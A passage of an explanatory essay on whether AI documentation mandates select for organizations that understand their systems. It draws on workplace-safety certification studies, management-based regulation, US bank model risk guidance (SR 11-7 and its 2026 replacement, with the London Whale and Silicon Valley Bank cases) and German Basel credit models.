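# Does AI regulatory compliance select for organizations that understand their systems?

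## What the question asks and how it can be tested

AI regulatory compliance is the work an organization does to show that the AI systems it makes or uses meet legal requirements. Much of that work is producing evidence, such as system descriptions, test results, written procedures and certificates. The EU AI Act requires such evidence from the makers of systems it classes as high-risk, and bank supervisors in the United States have long expected banks to have their statistical models independently checked. Makers of medical devices, food and chemicals have had similar duties for decades.

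One hope behind such duties is that a firm cannot describe how its system works without finding out. The worry is that a firm can describe almost anything if it pays enough people to write. For a hospital buying a certified diagnostic tool, the difference is whether the certificate shows that the vendor understands the tool or only that it could afford certification. Both the hope and the worry may be right at once, in different markets or for different firms under the same rule, so the question needs case-by-case evidence and fairly exact terms.

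Technical documentation describes a system's purpose, design, data, tests and limits, and a regulator or assessor may inspect it. A quality management system is an organization's set of written procedures for design, production, testing, complaints and correction, and auditors usually visit to see whether staff follow them. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body establishes before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. In the EU, the outside body is often a notified body, a private organization that a member state has authorized to assess products or quality systems. The firm being assessed pays its fee. Model validation, a term from banking, means that people other than the developers check whether a model is sound in concept and accurate in use.

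These procedures differ in how closely an outsider examines the system. An assessor can read a file, and an auditor can compare procedures with what staff do, without running the system. A validator has to run the model, or at least compare its forecasts with what happened. EU AI law also separates the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. A deployer may therefore have extensive documentation that someone else wrote.

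### What counts as understanding

An organization understands its system to the extent that it can, under test, predict what the system will do, trace why it did it, state where it fails, and change it safely. People also use "understanding" for anything from a feeling of familiarity to a full theory of a mechanism, but this definition is more usable because it gives a regulator more to check.

An examiner could run four tests of whether a lender understands the machine-learning model that scores its loan applications. To test prediction, the examiner gives staff a batch of applications the model has not yet scored, asks how many it will refuse and how many of those refusals will be mistakes, and then runs the model. To test tracing, the examiner picks one past refusal and asks which version of the model produced it, on what data, and which facts about the applicant led to the refusal. The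 lender needs data lineage for this, a record of where each piece of data came from, which systems it passed through and what it was used for. To test knowledge of limits, the examiner asks staff which kinds of applicant the model handles badly, then runs it on those applicants and on some that staff said it handles well. To test repair, the examiner has staff correct one known fault, then checks whether the fault is gone and whether anything else has broken.

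An organization can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a team may forecast a large neural network's average error rate quite well and still be unable to give a good explanation of any single output. Understanding therefore comes in degrees and in parts, and evidence about one part is weak evidence about the rest.

A complete file proves none of the four abilities. The people who run the system may not have written it; a consultant may have filled in a template, or a supplier may have sent the text with the software. The system may also have changed since the file was written. An assessor who checks for completeness checks only that each heading has something under it. A section on limits is complete if it warns that performance may vary with the quality of the data, but that is true of every system and doesn't help anyone predict how this one will behave. An organization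 may also have almost nothing written down and still pass the trials because three of its engineers know the system thoroughly. It would lose that knowledge if they resigned, which is a good reason to keep files but not to treat a file as proof of understanding.

### Three effects a mandate can have

Suppose that, some years after a documentation rule takes effect, the approved organizations understand their systems better than other organizations do. One explanation is selection for understanding, in which firms that already knew their systems met the rule easily, the others failed or stayed away, and no firm learned anything. Another is improvement of understanding, in which meeting the rule taught firms things they had not known about their systems. The difference matters a good deal to a lawmaker, because only improvement increases what firms know, but it hardly matters to a customer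 choosing between two suppliers, since the certificate is informative either way.

A mandate can also select for compliance capacity, meaning the staff, money and legal skill to produce the evidence a regulator asks for, whether or not anyone understands the system. The approved firms then differ from the rest in size and wealth, but they may understand their systems better, worse or about equally well. A rule can have all three effects at once, and they can offset one another. For example, a costly procedure can teach large firms something while driving out small firms that already knew it.

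The dispute predates AI regulation. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* describes two camps on ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards that organizations had adopted at more than 560,000 locations by the time of the paper. One camp reports that certification improves quality or productivity, or helps a firm keep its market. The other considers the standard too generic to improve any firm's performance, but accepts that it can signal good management.

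### Selection and improvement in workplace safety

Researchers have measured selection and improvement side by side in workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary standard for managing occupational health and safety, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. A site earned the certificate by putting the required processes in place, and did not have to reach any particular injury rate. It was therefore an open question whether certified sites were safer, much as it is an open question whether a firm with a complete compliance file understands its AI system.

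Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies to Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data on individual American workplaces. Two certification companies, which have an interest in the result, have described an earlier version of the work in more detail. According to LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast interview with the chair of the ISO committee on occupational safety, ten certification bodies supplied the names, addresses and dates of just over 1,300 certifications, and the injury data came from an annual survey of nearly 230,000 workplaces, which private employers must answer by law. The analysis included roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase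 performance throughout an organisation*, presumably because the survey covers only a sample of workplaces and many certified sites did not have usable data both before and after certification.

The researchers tested for selection by checking whether safer sites were more likely to seek the certificate, and found that they were. In the earlier version, according to LRQA, each additional injury or illness case was associated with a 21% drop in the odds that a site would adopt the standard within the next two years, and each case that caused lost working time was associated with a 36% drop.

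Measuring improvement requires more elaborate methods, since sites that start out safer also tend to be safer later. Viswanathan and her co-authors used propensity score matching, which pairs each certified site with an uncertified one whose recorded characteristics made it about equally likely to certify. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the change at each certified site with the change at its match. If a certified site goes from ten injuries a year to seven while its match goes from ten to nine, they would attribute two of the three avoided injuries to certification, because one would probably have been avoided anyway. They estimate that certification reduced all injury and illness cases by 20% and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

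The method removes the effects of fixed differences between sites and of trends that both share, such as a recession. It can't separate the certificate's effect from that of another change at the certified site at the same time. For example, a new plant manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and fix the guard rails, which would have improved safety even without the certificate.

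A second large comparison had a different result. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, from 2010 to 2018. Two years before certification, the adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, the gap was almost unchanged at 15%. The researchers also found no decrease in reportable accidents of all kinds.

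Dyreborg and colleagues point out that the Danish figures, which look like pure selection, may partly reflect workplaces becoming safer while they prepared for the certificate. Some of the improvement would then have come before the date from which it is measured. The American estimate of selection has the same weakness because it relies on injuries in the two years before adoption, when many sites must have been preparing. The problem will probably be worse in a similar study of an AI law, since firms begin to prepare when a legislature passes the law, or when it looks likely to. A baseline taken on the day the duties begin would treat what firms learned while preparing as knowledge they had all along.

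Selection does not have to favor the better performers. Two smaller Spanish studies, which LRQA also mentions, found that organizations had worse accident rates than others when they chose to certify. This is plausible because a firm with a bad record has the most to gain from a certificate, and perhaps from the system behind it.

Three things limit how far this evidence applies to AI. OHSAS 18001 was voluntary, so selection happened when organizations decided whether to apply, whereas under a mandate it depends on which organizations fail, leave the market or never enter it. The American survey also supplied injury counts that employers had to keep by law, but no agency counts failures of understanding. And the data do not establish why injuries fell. The certified sites may have learned where their hazards were, or they may have bought better equipment on an auditor's advice. The American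 result is good evidence that a process standard can change what happens on the shop floor, but only indirect evidence that organizations learn from it.

### An invented market

Workplace comparisons of this kind cannot show how a requirement sorts firms by wealth, because they group safe sites that could not afford the certificate with all other uncertified sites. Some invented numbers illustrate this.

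A small firm that understands its system earns 200,000 euros a year from it, while a large firm that doesn't understand its own earns 40 million. A regulator now requires each firm to prepare a file and renew it every year, at a cost of 300,000 euros a year. The small firm would lose 100,000 euros a year by complying, so it withdraws. The large firm pays less than 1% of its earnings and stays. The only approved firm now has a complete file but doesn't understand its system. The regulator didn't intend this and may not notice, because the firm that could have shown the difference has withdrawn.

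Now let the file cost 100,000 euros and let the regulator add a test. Firms that understand their systems pass it 90% of the time, and firms that do not pass it 30% of the time. Both kinds find it worth applying. If 100 of each apply, the regulator approves 90 that understand and 30 that do not, and 90 out of 120 is 75%. In general, if a share *s* of applicants understand their systems, and firms with and without understanding pass at rates *p* and *q*, then

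share of approved firms that understand = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

The result depends on the applicants as much as on the test. If only one applicant in ten understands its system, only 25% of the firms approved with the same test understand theirs. If the regulator had added the test but left the file at 300,000 euros, the share would have stayed at zero, because the firms that understand their systems would not have applied.

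Suppose next that consultants learn what the test contains and coach the firms that lack understanding until they too pass 90% of the time. The regulator then approves 90 of each kind, and the share of approved firms that understand their systems falls to 50%, the same as among the applicants. The test still costs money and fails one firm in ten, but buyers can no longer use a pass to judge whether a firm understands its systems.

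If the coaching had instead taught those 100 firms how their systems behave, the pass rate would again have risen to 90% and the regulator would again have approved 180 firms, but all 180 would understand their systems. The regulator's statistics would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to retest the approved firms on cases the consultants have not seen.

Counting firms can also mislead. In the version with the uncoached test, three-quarters of the approved firms understand their systems, but these 90 firms are small and earn 18 million euros in total, while the other 30 are large and earn 1.2 billion. Measured by earnings, which may better reflect the number of people affected, understood systems make up about 1.5% of the approved market.

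### Learning by planning

Scholars of regulation have long debated whether firms learn about their systems from real mandates or only learn how to pass. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) is the standard statement of the more hopeful view. It observes that most rules prescribe either a technology (install this filter) or a result (emit no more than this much). Management-based regulation is a third kind, which requires a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow the plan, but leaves the content to the firm. The paper recommends this approach where regulators cannot easily measure the result and where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all. AI systems seem to meet both conditions.

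Their leading example is HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), the American food safety regime. A meat plant must chart each stage of its process, list what could contaminate the food there, choose the points where it can control those hazards, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and find the cause when a reading exceeds the limit. The rule leaves the plant to identify the hazards, on the theory that its staff know the line far better than any inspector.

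Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to explain why a firm might need a law to make it learn about its own business. Planning costs a firm *C*. Carrying out the plan brings it a net payoff *M*, which it learns only after planning, so it has to decide whether to plan based on the expected payoff, *E(M)*. If *E(M)* exceeds *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any law. A law can change what the firm does when *E(M)* is below *C* but *M* would in fact be positive. For example, a firm that sees a 10% chance of finding a saving of $1 million will not spend $150,000 looking for it, even if the saving is there. If a law requires the firm to look, it will act on what it finds out of self-interest. This is the purest form of the improvement effect, and it is the basis of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan for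 using less but does not require them to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

The two scholars think *M* is more often negative as well, because fixing the hazards a firm finds costs it money and benefits other people. In that case the regulator must enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Enforcing only the follow-through can backfire. Suppose the same firm has a 10% chance of finding its $1 million saving and a 10% chance of uncovering a danger that the regulator will force it to remove for $2 million. Even if the study were free, the firm's expected payoff from looking would be minus $100,000, so it would rather not know. This may be the article's most useful result for AI, since it describes how a rule could reward ignorance by penalizing the faults that firms discover without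 obliging them to search.

Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the evidence they collected was mixed. After HACCP began, the Department of Agriculture found Salmonella in its meat and poultry samples about 10 to 60% less often than before, depending on the product. These are simple before-and-after figures, and the department had also set limits on Salmonella itself, so planning cannot explain the whole decline. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis, which was the part of planning that was supposed to produce the knowledge, was incomplete. Contamination may have fallen anyway because a partial analysis was enough to catch the worst hazards, or because of the limits and the extra cleaning.

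Inspectors stationed in the meat plants could judge whether staff followed the plan but not whether the plan was any good. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees seafood, visited fish processors once a year. In about half of those visits, the product line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspector could only review paperwork. A firm in that situation has little reason to write down a hazard that an inspector would never spot and that would be expensive to fix, yet these are the hazards for which the regulator most needs the firm's expertise. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* concludes that the environmental versions of this approach can yield positive results, but probably not large or dependable enough ones to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

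### Complying in symbols

The less hopeful side draws on Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law who studied how American employers responded to civil rights legislation. The Civil Rights Act forbade discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin but didn't clearly define discrimination. According to the summary of her 1992 article "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, employers therefore had to work out for themselves what the term meant and how to measure their own compliance. They responded with things an outsider could see, such as written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices.

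Symbolic compliance occurs when such policies, offices and documents signal obedience to a rule but daily practice does not change. It does not require bad faith, since the people who staff the new office may fully believe in it. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, extended the argument with a theory she called legal endogeneity. Managers' ideas of what compliance looks like spread between organizations until judges see them everywhere and begin to treat having a policy as evidence that the employer obeyed the law. The regulated organizations have then partly written the standard by which courts judge them, and a civil rights statute may do little to reduce inequality at work.

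Edelman argues that three conditions favor this outcome: the law is ambiguous, nobody has a clear measure of the result, and intermediaries such as lawyers and compliance professionals stand between the law and the organization. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, reviewing Edelman's book, found all three especially prominent in financial regulation. They would be at least as prominent under an AI rule that required "appropriate" risk management, set no test of whether anyone understood the system, and left firms to buy interpretations of it from consultants.

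If management-based regulation works for AI as its supporters argue, organizations should do better on the four trials after documenting a system than before. The gains should be largest where nobody previously had a reason to examine the system, and smaller where the regulator cannot judge the quality of the analysis. There should also be evidence of how the gains came about, such as faults that staff found while preparing the file, or systems that a firm redesigned or withdrew because of what it found. Edelman's theory predicts longer files, more committees and more people with "compliance" in their titles, while scores on the trials barely change. Files from different firms should grow more alike because the same advisers write them, and regulators should come to accept these structures as proof of compliance.

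Neither theory is mainly about firm size. Genuine planning and a convincing show of it both cost money, so small firms may leave the market whichever theory is correct. Showing that regulation selects for compliance capacity requires separate evidence about which firms withdrew, which gained customers, and whether the survivors stand out for their budgets or for their test results.

Coglianese and Lazer also warn that firms may treat planning as a paper exercise, and both sides would expect this when criteria are vague and inspections are rare. They disagree about what happens when the regulator starts to examine the analysis itself. On the management-based view, firms then have to learn. Edelman's theory gives reason to doubt this, because examiners may get their idea of a good analysis from the same professionals who write the files. In that case, stricter examination produces better-written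 files.

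## Bank model risk guidance in the United States

American bank supervisors have asked banks for evidence that they understand their models since at least 2000, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on model validation. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve extended that guidance to the whole life of a model, from design to retirement. Bankers call the result SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that issued it. A shorter text replaced it on April 17, 2026.

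The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers credit scores, forecasts of deposit withdrawals and most machine learning. The agencies saw two main ways a model can do harm. It may contain a mistake, or it may be sound but unsuited to its use, such as when a bank applies a model built on one group of borrowers to a very different group.

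### The design of SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) calls for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its assumptions and its limits. This standard is harder to meet with boilerplate than a list of required headings would be, because an examiner can give the file to someone who doesn't know the model and ask what it will do if interest rates double. The agencies also noted that the people who know a model best often see little point in documenting it, and told banks to give them incentives to do so.

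Banks were also expected to keep an inventory of their models, including those in development or recently retired. Each entry would list the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validation. Because one model's output is often another's input, a bank without an inventory may not know which other models an error has affected.

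Validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the theory, the data and the choice of variables. They change the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps, and try extreme values to find where the model stops working.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check that the data and code are what they should be and compare the model with alternatives. They also study overrides, the cases in which employees set the model's output aside. If overrides are frequent, or regularly improve on the model, it probably needs rebuilding.
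- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares forecasts with what happened. In back-testing, one form of this, the comparison uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

These procedures roughly match the four tests of understanding. Outcomes analysis tests prediction, extreme inputs test knowledge of limits, and the checks on data and code make tracing possible. For repair, the agencies recommended running the old and adjusted models side by side against real results and treating a lack of improvement as a warning. The main gap is that validation can show that the validators understand a model even if the traders or loan officers who rely on it do not.

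The guidance rested on a principle that the agencies called effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. The challengers need competence, which is mostly technical skill and knowledge of the business. They also need the right incentives, which are stronger when they did not build the model and their pay does not depend on approving it. Finally, they need enough influence to get their findings acted on. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested checking for influence by looking for cases in which validation had changed a model or restricted its use.

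SR 11-7 is management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, since each bank wrote its own policies and examiners judged them. It had an advantage over the food safety regime they studied, because banks' forecasts can be compared with outcomes every day or every quarter, which leaves a record of their accuracy. If organizations learn anything from being required to plan, they should learn it here. Nevertheless, two large supervised banks suffered failures in which a model played a central part.

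### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the man who held them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale.

The office measured its risk by value at risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means that the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 20. JPMorgan set a limit on the office's VaR, and *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) reports that the office exceeded it four days in a row in January 2012. On January 30, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, the office switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR immediately fell by about half. This ended the breach without the office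 having to sell anything.

JPMorgan later published a task force report on the losses, and Radamisto's *The Importance of Excel* (2013), a blog post, reproduces its account of the model. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and an employee had to copy figures by hand from one to the next. One of the spreadsheets contained a formula for the relative change in a rate. If the old rate is *a* and the new rate is *b*, the modeler meant to divide the change by the average of the two:

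(*b* − *a*) / ((*a* + *b*) / 2).

The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

(*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*).

The formula should have calculated a rise from 100 to 110 as 10/105, or 9.5%, but it gave 10/210, or 4.8%. It halves every change, so it also halves volatility, which measures how widely the changes scatter. For a simple position, VaR is proportional to volatility and would halve too.

The evidence doesn't establish that the formula error explains the whole fall in reported VaR. The task force wrote only that the error "likely" muted volatility by a factor of two and lowered VaR. The new model also differed from the old one by design, and might have given a lower figure even if every formula had been correct.

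The bank's Model Review Group was responsible for catching such problems. According to Radamisto, the group noticed the copying by hand and a few other problems before the model went into use, but approved it anyway, saying that the office should automate it and fix another significant flaw. After the losses, the group looked again and found that nobody had automated the model and that it contained several more errors, including the one in the formula. The task force also reported that the group had not compared the new model's results with the old one's because it assumed a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. SR 11-7 recommended this kind of benchmarking, and a sudden halving of risk should have prompted questions.

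Outcomes analysis could have exposed an error of this size quickly. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses exceed a correct 95% VaR on one day in 20 and a figure half that size on about one day in five. In a month of 21 trading days, that is about four days instead of one. A correct model would produce four or more such days in only about 2% of months. Real trading losses do not follow a bell curve exactly, but the bank could have tested the new model on several past months before relying on it.

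JPMorgan's reviewers seem not to have known about the formula error until after the losses, so in that case the bank lacked understanding. They knew enough about the problems with the spreadsheets, but lacked the influence to enforce their own condition that the model be automated. Under SR 11-7, a bank was not to use a model with significant deficiencies until it had resolved them, except under very tight constraints. The Chief Investment Office was over its limit and had an obvious interest in quick approval. The task force found that the office had pressed for this, and that the reviewers may have overlooked operational flaws as a result. The two failings are probably connected, because automating the model would have meant rewriting the formulas, which would have given someone a good chance of finding the mistake.

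JPMorgan was the largest bank in the country and had the capacity to comply. It had a review group, an approval procedure and a written list of conditions, and an examiner who checked only procedure could have found all three in order.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of the money of its customers, technology start-ups and their investors, into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It failed on March 10, 2023, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve's review of its supervision of the bank, published the following month, describes a model change that had made the risk from rising interest rates look smaller.

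The model estimated the economic value of the bank's equity, which is the present value of what it owns minus the present value of what it owes. Higher interest rates reduce the value of the bank's bonds, but they also reduce the present value of what it owes on deposits that will stay for years at a low rate. The result depends heavily on how long the bank assumes its depositors will stay.

A hypothetical bank shows how heavily estimated interest rate risk can depend on the assumed duration of deposits. The bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of deposits, so its equity is $10 billion. Its assets have a duration of five years, so their value falls by about 5% for each percentage point that rates rise. A two-point rise therefore reduces the value of the assets by about $10 billion. If the bank assumes that its deposits have a duration of two years, the value of those liabilities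 falls by $3.6 billion, leaving a loss of $6.4 billion, or 64% of equity. If it assumes four years, the liabilities fall by $7.2 billion and the loss is $2.8 billion, or 28% of equity. Changing this assumption would take a bank with a 30% limit from a serious breach to compliance, even though its bonds and depositors stayed the same.

Silicon Valley Bank did much the same in April 2022. It had breached its own limit on this measure, and it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits, relying on a consultant's study and some analysis of its own. This removed the breach, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers observed that the bank had not reduced the risk on its balance sheet, and they judged the new assumption poorly supported. Much of the deposit money had arrived too recently to have a history, rising interest rates tend to make depositors leave sooner, and the bank's customers were unlike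 those of other banks.

Nobody had good data on how long these depositors would stay, but the bank did not need a precise answer, because its model had already shown, correctly, that rising rates could do great damage. The bank needed someone who could insist on selling bonds or buying protection against higher rates, or at least reject the new assumption. It then went without a chief risk officer for most of the rest of 2022. Supervisors could also put pressure on the bank, but they were slow to do so. According to the review, examiners saw weaknesses in the bank's management of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022.

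The text of SR 11-7 covered this situation fairly well. Banks were supposed to make adjustments conservatively and have them independently reviewed, and assuming that depositors will stay longer is the opposite of conservative when a bank is at risk from rising rates. The agencies had also warned that model users seldom question results that favor them. But a rule that relies on documentation would not have stopped the change, because the bank had a study to document it.

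Neither case shows that SR 11-7 had no effect. When a reviewer blocks a bad model, the bank loses nothing and nobody writes a report about it, so the public evidence is mostly of failed reviews. The two cases do suggest that influence is the part of effective challenge most often missing. At each bank, someone had a warning, and the bank got a more favorable number while it was over a limit.

### The replacement of April 2026

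The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, issued the same text. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge but drops much of the detail around them.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
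|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets, plus smaller ones with significant model risk |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply theory to produce estimates | Only complex ones, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| How often to review | Every model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
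| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
| Use before validation | When validation is not feasible, for instance for lack of data, with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

Under the new text, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism." This changes the law less than it seems to, because guidance was never binding, and under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners were already not supposed to criticize a bank merely for departing from it. A footnote also preserves the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The practical effect may be larger. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners hesitated even when they had a list of things that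 banks should do. Now an examiner who finds that nobody has checked a bank's deposit assumptions has to argue that this is unsafe, and cannot simply point to such a list.

The revised guidance cuts the discussion of documentation from three paragraphs to two sentences, which say that adequate documentation supports continuity and helps a bank track recommendations and exceptions and manage repairs. It drops the standard that documentation should be clear to a reader unfamiliar with the model, which was the only standard that tied a bank's files to somebody's understanding. A bank can still write for such a reader, but an examiner who wants it to will find no support in the guidance.

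The new guidance also holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how a bank organizes its risk management. The Federal Reserve and OCC had taken a similar position in 2011, when they wrote that independence was not an end in itself and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. JPMorgan's experience supports the point, since having a separate review group did not guarantee a good review. But the 2011 guidance also spelled out the powers reviewers needed. Validators were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to their superiors, and control staff were to be able to restrict a model's use. The new guidance says that challengers should have enough "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change, but doesn't explain what that requires. Given how the two banks failed, dropping those specific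 powers may be the most damaging of the cuts.

Another cut is directly relevant to the London Whale. The older text described spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk and called for strict quality control of the code that runs a model. The new text omits both points and excludes simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets" from the definition of a model. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistical theory. But its mistake was in simple arithmetic, and a bank that reads the exclusion broadly might examine the theory closely without checking the spreadsheet.

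Many banks buy models from vendors, so they are in the same position as the hospital with the certified diagnostic tool. In 2011 the agencies told these banks to require vendors to show how their products worked, provide test results and clearly state the products' limits. If a vendor would not show its code, the bank was to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models. It was also to keep as much knowledge as possible in-house and plan for losing the vendor. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still understand the product's design, data and performance, and compare its output with real outcomes. The guidance acknowledges that the bank may never receive the code, data or methodology. It no longer tells banks to demand evidence from vendors or to prepare for losing one. This is perhaps more realistic for a small bank dealing with a large vendor, but it also removes an argument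 the bank could have used in negotiations.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code, and agentic ones, which carry out tasks with some independence. The stated reason is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving." Other machine learning stays in scope. The 2011 definition arguably also excluded a chatbot that drafts letters, since its output is not a quantitative estimate, but it would have covered a language model that estimates a borrower's income from bank statements. Under SR 26-2, a bank that replaces a simple statistical model with a language model takes that task out of the guidance, although it will probably find the new system harder to trace and its failures harder to foresee. A footnote leaves the choice of controls for such systems to the bank's own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the change,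 says that the agencies plan to ask soon for information on how banks use AI, including these systems.

### Whether the change was wise

The agencies cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling as their reasons, and there is a good case for concentrating on fewer models. Suppose a bank has 400 models, 40 of which could do it serious harm, and spends 50 hours a year reviewing each one. That is 20,000 hours, roughly the work of ten people, and 18,000 of them go to models that hardly matter. If the bank skipped half of these minor models each year, it could spend five and a half times as many hours on the 40 important ones. SR 26-2 allows a bank to do little more with its immaterial models than identify them and watch for signs that they are becoming important. JPMorgan's VaR model and Silicon Valley Bank's deposit model would both have ranked near the top of any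 sensible list of important models.

The case is also strong for small banks. The 2011 text already allowed a community bank to do much less than a large one, but banks or their examiners do not seem to have relied on that. In 2025 the OCC saw a need to state that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. The cost of a validation depends more on the model than on the size of the bank, so a strict reading is hardest on the banks with the fewest people to do the work. Relief for these banks reduces selection for compliance capacity, and they may lose little understanding if their models are few and simple.

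The argument against the change is mostly about large banks. Both failures happened at banks far above the $30 billion threshold, so it would not have exempted either of them, but the softer wording applies to large banks too. Banks also decide for themselves which models are material. A business unit that wants to avoid scrutiny now has a reason to argue that its model is unimportant, much as JPMorgan's investment office had a reason to want a quick approval. A trading desk that is over its limit might also claim "an urgent business need". Regulators could have dropped the yearly review of minor models and exempted small banks while keeping the full 2011 text for models that could cause a large bank to fail.

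No causal study of SR 11-7 seems to exist, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the guidance made banks' forecasts more accurate, whether any improvement was worth the cost of the validators, or what banks gained or lost when the guidance ended. Its effect is hard to isolate partly because the Federal Reserve and the OCC applied it to all their banks at once, in years when annual stress tests and new capital rules were also pushing large banks to improve their models. Comparing banks with large and small validation teams would not isolate the effect either, since well-run banks may hire more validators.

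The staggered adoption of the 2011 guidance may still allow a useful comparison. According to the OCC, the FDIC did not adopt it until June 2017, six years after the other two agencies. A researcher could match banks under the FDIC with similar banks under the other agencies and compare how far each group's loan-loss forecasts missed actual losses before 2011, between 2011 and 2017, and after 2017. If banks learned from the guidance, forecasts at the banks covered first should have improved relative to the others after 2011, and the gap should have begun to narrow after 2017. Supervisors are best placed to make this comparison because banks' internal forecasts are mostly confidential. They could also start now to record the forecast errors of banks just above and just below $30 billion.

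## Credit risk models approved by European bank supervisors

Researchers can study banks' forecasts more easily in Germany, where the central bank's register of large loans includes each bank's own estimate of how likely the borrower is to default. German banks also had more to gain from supervisory approval than American banks did under SR 11-7, because the estimates from approved credit models determined how much capital a German bank needed.

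A bank's capital is money from its shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks tend to want less capital than the public would like, partly because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout make borrowing cheap. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed on an international minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets, known as Basel I. To calculate its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplied each loan or other asset by a fixed risk weight and added up the results. Corporate loans generally had a weight of 100%, so a loan to a struggling manufacturer needed no more capital than a loan to a solid one, although it earned more interest.

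Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks either keep the fixed weights, now called the standard approach, or apply to set the weights with their own models. In the basic version of this internal approach, the bank estimates only the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates other quantities, such as how much it would lose in a default. To get approval, a bank had to convince supervisors that its models and management systems distinguished good borrowers from bad ones and produced reasonably accurate estimates. It also had to have used the models in its own business for at least three years. After approval, it had to validate them annually and correct them if defaults did not match the estimates. This was management-based regulation with a large reward, since a bank that could identify its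 safe borrowers needed less capital for them.

### How a lower estimate saves capital

If a bank makes an unsecured loan of 10 million euros to a company with an estimated probability of default (PD) of 0.38%, it needs 800,000 euros of capital under the standard approach. Under the basic internal approach, the Basel formula turns this PD into a risk weight of about 65%, and the bank needs 519,000 euros. If the correct PD is 0.49%, the risk weight should be 73% and the capital 585,000 euros. The low estimate reduces the bank's required capital by 66,000 euros without making the borrower less likely to default.

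Under the formula, required capital rises fastest with the probability of default (PD) for the safest borrowers. Raising a PD from 0.06% to 0.53% more than triples the required capital, from 1.9% of the loan to 6.1%. A small understatement of PD therefore saves the most capital where defaults are rarest, which is also where a supervisor would find it hardest to detect.

### Two banks lending to the same firm

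Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether banks' estimates changed once capital depended on them. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 applied to use the internal approach. Each divided its loans into portfolios, usually by business unit, and had up to five years to move them all to that approach. Supervisors examined the models for each portfolio separately, roughly in order of application, and held back those with too little data or poor results. So for several years, the same bank had some loans in approved portfolios and others in portfolios awaiting approval. It had to report a PD for both, but only those in approved portfolios affected its capital.

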